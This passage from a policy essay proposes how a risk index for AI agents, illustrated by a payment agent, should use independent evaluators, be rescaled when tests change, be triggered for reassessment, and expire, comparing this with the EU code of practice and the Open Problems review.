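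Dividing the work between the developer and an evaluator it had not chosen would keep most of the advantages of both. The developer would provide its logs, its own test results and access to the system, and the evaluator would select the tests and calculate the score. The evaluator would need this access because tests that examine only a model's outputs can miss risks.

The code requires independent evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer must also give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than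 30 business days.

### Keeping the index current

Each score should include the version numbers of both the system and the index, since an index's formula can change as much as AIVSS's did.

When the makers of an index replace its tests, they should run the old and new tests on the same old agents, so they need to keep working copies of several agents, including their tools. Suppose three agents fail 1%, 2% and 4% of the old tests and 3%, 6% and 12% of the new ones. Each fails three times as often on the new tests, so a new agent that fails 6% of them is comparable to one that failed 2% of the old tests. This conversion is less reliable for agents far outside the range that the old ones cover. If the three agents had instead failed 6%, 3% and 12% of the new tests, their order would have changed and no simple conversion would work. The makers should then start a new series of scores.

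Certain events should lead to a new score before the old one expires. The European Commission's code requires developers to update their report on a model if any of these materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable:

- new training, new tools or more computing power in use
- a change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near-miss involving the model or a similar one
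- new evidence that the tests were inaccurate or unrealistic

If the developer changes a model deliberately, it must complete the update before releasing the change. The list is sensible, but the word "materially" could let a developer treat a change as minor. An index could add fixed triggers. For example, allowing the payment agent to add new payees would always require new tests, and doubling its monthly tasks would always require a new calculation. The calculation takes little effort if only the number of tasks has changed.

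Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each raise the risk by 5%, the total increase is 63%, though each version may seem about as safe as the one before. Ziosi and colleagues say that comparing risk with a shifting baseline may have this "boiling frog" effect. An index should therefore compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

The code partly prevents this drift. A developer may skip some requirements for a model that is no more capable than a "safe reference model" and has no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The second option is weaker, since an older model may never have had a full assessment.

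Finally, every score needs an expiry date. The code requires a new report every six months on a developer's most capable models, unless their capabilities, propensities and access to tools have stayed the same. Six months is a reasonable limit for the payment agent too, but it should apply even if the agent hasn't changed, because attackers may have found new methods. A small company that can't afford two full evaluations a year could repeat a random sample of the tests and run the full set only if the results had changed. Once a score expires, the index should display "expired" instead of the old result, and the agent should lose any permissions that depended on the score. Otherwise an operator could keep a good score by never having the agent retested.

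### Comparison with the EU code and the *Open Problems* review

The code covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models and focuses on large-scale risks. It might therefore apply to the model inside the payment agent, but not normally to the agent's wrong payments. The *Open Problems* review covers a wider range of risks, but it identifies unsolved problems and deliberately doesn't propose solutions.

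| Part of the index | European Commission | Ziosi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or words | Limits should relate to harm, not just capability |
| Unit | The model, taking account of the systems that may contain it | No consistent way to set boundaries |
| Exposure | Number of users and access to tools are possible sources of risk | Developers pay too little attention to access and context |
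| Safeguards | Tests under attack, and the chance that a safeguard will weaken | Many have no long record of use |
| Overall decision | Each risk and the overall risk must be acceptable | Unclear whether one unacceptable risk should decide the whole |
| Updating | Set triggers, and usually a report every six months | No established way to link data on use and harm to earlier estimates |

The code already requires most of the information that the payment agent's index would use. The largest difference is that the code lets developers express the result in words, such as by rating a risk as "moderate" or its probability as "unlikely". Two developers may use the same word for different levels of risk, and nobody can check the calibration of either rating. Developers also decide what level of risk is acceptable and define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities.

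This flexibility is defensible. We have hardly any historical data on a risk such as loss of control, so an exact probability would be mostly guesswork. An index could instead use a broad probability band, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. This would still allow comparisons, and enough experience could eventually prove the band wrong.

The *Open Problems* review raises the more general concern that simplified scores may end the discussion of a risk too early. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to score. An index should therefore be published with a list of the harms it leaves out. For the payment agent, the list might include unfair treatment of small suppliers. If the agent regularly paid them late, their businesses could suffer even if it never made a wrong payment.
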